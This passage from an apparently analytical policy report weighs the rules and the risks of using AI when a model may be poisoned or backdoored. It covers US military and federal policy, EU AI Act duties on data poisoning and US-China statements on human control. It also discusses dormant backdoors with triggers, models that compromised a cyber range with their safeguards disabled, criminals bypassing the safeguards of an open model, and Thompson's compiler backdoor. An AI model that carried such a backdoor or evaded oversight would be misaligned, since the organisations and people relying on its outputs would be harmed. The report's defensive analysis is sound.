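The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sets guidelines to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead a weapon to attack an unintended target. It also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

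The directive covers weapon systems, so it leaves a gap where software only recommends targets to a person. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would close much of that gap, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The bill would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports or materially influences decisions on the use of force, including planning and target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, whose disagreements act as a check. AI planning lacks this check, he said, because it is almost impossible to follow how the system reached its answer.

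The Senate committee's draft would require the department to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association). Neither draft is law. Congress was still weighing provisions for the annual defence bill on 3 December, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026) reports.

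NSPM-11 also required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, including shorter testing and less room for human judgement. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anyone who relies on the 2023 text should check whether a newer version has replaced it.

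These rules all concern how much a person takes part in a decision. But a commander can exercise judgement and still be wrong if every source on the screen came through the same manipulated model, so independent evidence matters at least as much as human approval.

### Federal rules outside national security

Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, governs most other federal uses. It requires agencies to test high-impact uses before deployment, monitor them, provide human oversight and stop any that do not comply. NSPM-11 treated M-25-21 as current in June 2026 and called for the new national-security policy to match it where appropriate.

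M-25-21's "high-impact" category is close to the "restrict" category, but it depends mainly on how a use affects people's rights or safety. A model that ranks alerts at a tax office might not qualify, even though criminals would gain from corrupting it. An agency that meets the federal requirements may therefore still need to ask who would want to attack the model.

Rules also govern what information staff may give a model. A March 2026 notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) covers the use of AI with classified and controlled information. The office says agencies often adopt AI faster than anyone can write guidance for it.

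### The EU AI Act and data poisoning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must guard against poisoning of the training data and of pretrained components. The high-risk list includes many uses in employment, so it would usually cover a tool that screens job applicants. Software that only protects a network is generally not on the list, so Article 15 probably doesn't apply to the company's triage model.

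The duty does not yet apply because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that will turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

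Those standards will matter greatly for language models, because a company that builds a screening tool on someone else's pretrained model usually cannot show that the training data is clean. It can test the tool, limit what the tool may do and demand information from the supplier. If these measures are enough to meet the standards, the law will support restricted use. If the standards require proof that the training data is clean, few providers could comply using a model trained on the web.

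The act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a European intelligence unit would have to set its own requirements.

### US and Chinese statements on human control

After the US and Chinese presidents discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described the agreement much more broadly, as covering "any military decisions" made by AI.

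China's language was more general. Its account of the November talks said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that China had also used the phrase around the leaders' September talks.

Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement is therefore a political statement that nobody can yet enforce or verify.

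Its wording would also permit some uses that belong under "avoid for now". A human is "involved" if an officer spends ten seconds approving a model's list of targets. Countries have not even agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so negotiators would have trouble drafting tighter wording. A useful agreement would have to specify what evidence the person sees and how long they have to check it.

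### Waiting for provenance may mean waiting for ever

One objection to caution is that no one may ever produce a full history of the training data for a large web-trained model, so an organisation that waits for one could go without the benefits of AI indefinitely. On the invented figures, a company that postponed alert summaries would give up $400,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $1,000, assuming a 1% chance of manipulation.

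The objection is correct for uses like this one, which do not have to wait. Organisations can already carry out the checks that drafting, alert summaries and restricted coding depend on. For unattended response, the company can gather its own evidence by gradually expanding the model's role while limiting the damage it could do.

A military may well have to hold off permanently on using a web-trained language model to select targets. That seems acceptable, because it can pursue narrower systems trained on its own data and keep using human planners. Every decision to wait should include a review date. An annual review would be reasonable, with an earlier one if a supplier opens its data or a new test becomes available.

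### Refusing AI could leave defenders behind

A stronger objection is that attackers will use AI whatever defenders decide. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

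A real network would be harder to attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models extra access. However, criminals can download GLM-5.3 and bypass its safeguards, so they do not need OpenAI's models. The US government takes the risk seriously and created a voluntary scheme in June to assess the cyber abilities of frontier models, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes.

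Evidence on what defenders lose by refusing AI is much weaker. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that breaches cost organisations with extensive AI and automation in their security work about $1.9 million less on average than those with none. IBM sells such products, and the organisations that buy them may have larger budgets and better staff. The figure also covers older forms of automation, so it does not isolate what a generative model adds.

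The backlog of alerts gives a more direct reason to think that refusal has a cost. Suppose the company's analysts can read half of the 3,000 alerts that arrive each day. Its simple rules place 80% of the alerts about real intrusions in the half they read. A clean model would place 95% of them there, while a manipulated model would hide them all. The model finds more intrusions as long as:

*p* < 1 − 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 16%

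These figures are also invented, and the assumption about manipulation is pessimistic, since a backdoor would normally hide only intrusions by someone who knew the trigger. The comparison suggests that a company with a large backlog should use a model to rank alerts, as long as people still check a sample of those it ranks low. A company that already reads nearly every alert has much less to gain.

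The best argument for unattended response is speed, because an AI attacker may steal data before an analyst wakes up and approves a countermeasure. The company can respond quickly without a language model by writing ordinary software rules that automatically isolate a laptop when it shows clear signs of infection. The model can help engineers improve the rules during the day, when people have time to review the changes.

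### People and ordinary software are untrusted too

Organisations already rely on employees who might be dishonest and on software whose code they have never read. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic account of this problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described how an attacker could hide a backdoor in a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into software a computer can run:

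1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the computer's login program.
2. The attacker also makes it add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of the compiler.
3. The attacker compiles the altered compiler once, then removes the changes from its source code.

Anyone who inspects the source code will now find nothing wrong, but every compiler built with the altered one will contain the backdoor. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not entirely write themselves.

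It is unreasonable to demand certainty from a model when no other tool offers it. Most publicly confirmed attacks on AI suppliers have come through ordinary software and stolen logins, so a company whose administrators share a password has a more urgent problem than a model drafting reports.

But David Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes a way to detect Thompson's attack. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the final program matches the suspect compiler exactly, the suspect contains nothing that is missing from its source, unless the second compiler has the same backdoor. The method works because a compiler can produce the same output every time, but developers cannot exactly reproduce a large model's training, and a model has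 no source code that a reviewer could read to learn what it will do.

Employees also differ from models in that an organisation can interview them, divide a sensitive task between two of them and prosecute one who sells secrets. A dishonest analyst can mishandle only the alerts they see, while a backdoored model may read every alert at thousands of companies.

The five questions apply equally well to people and programs. The company would not let a new contractor disconnect its servers alone on the first night, but it might after two years of good work. A long record should count for less with a model, because a backdoor can stay inactive for just as long and still activate the first time its trigger appears.
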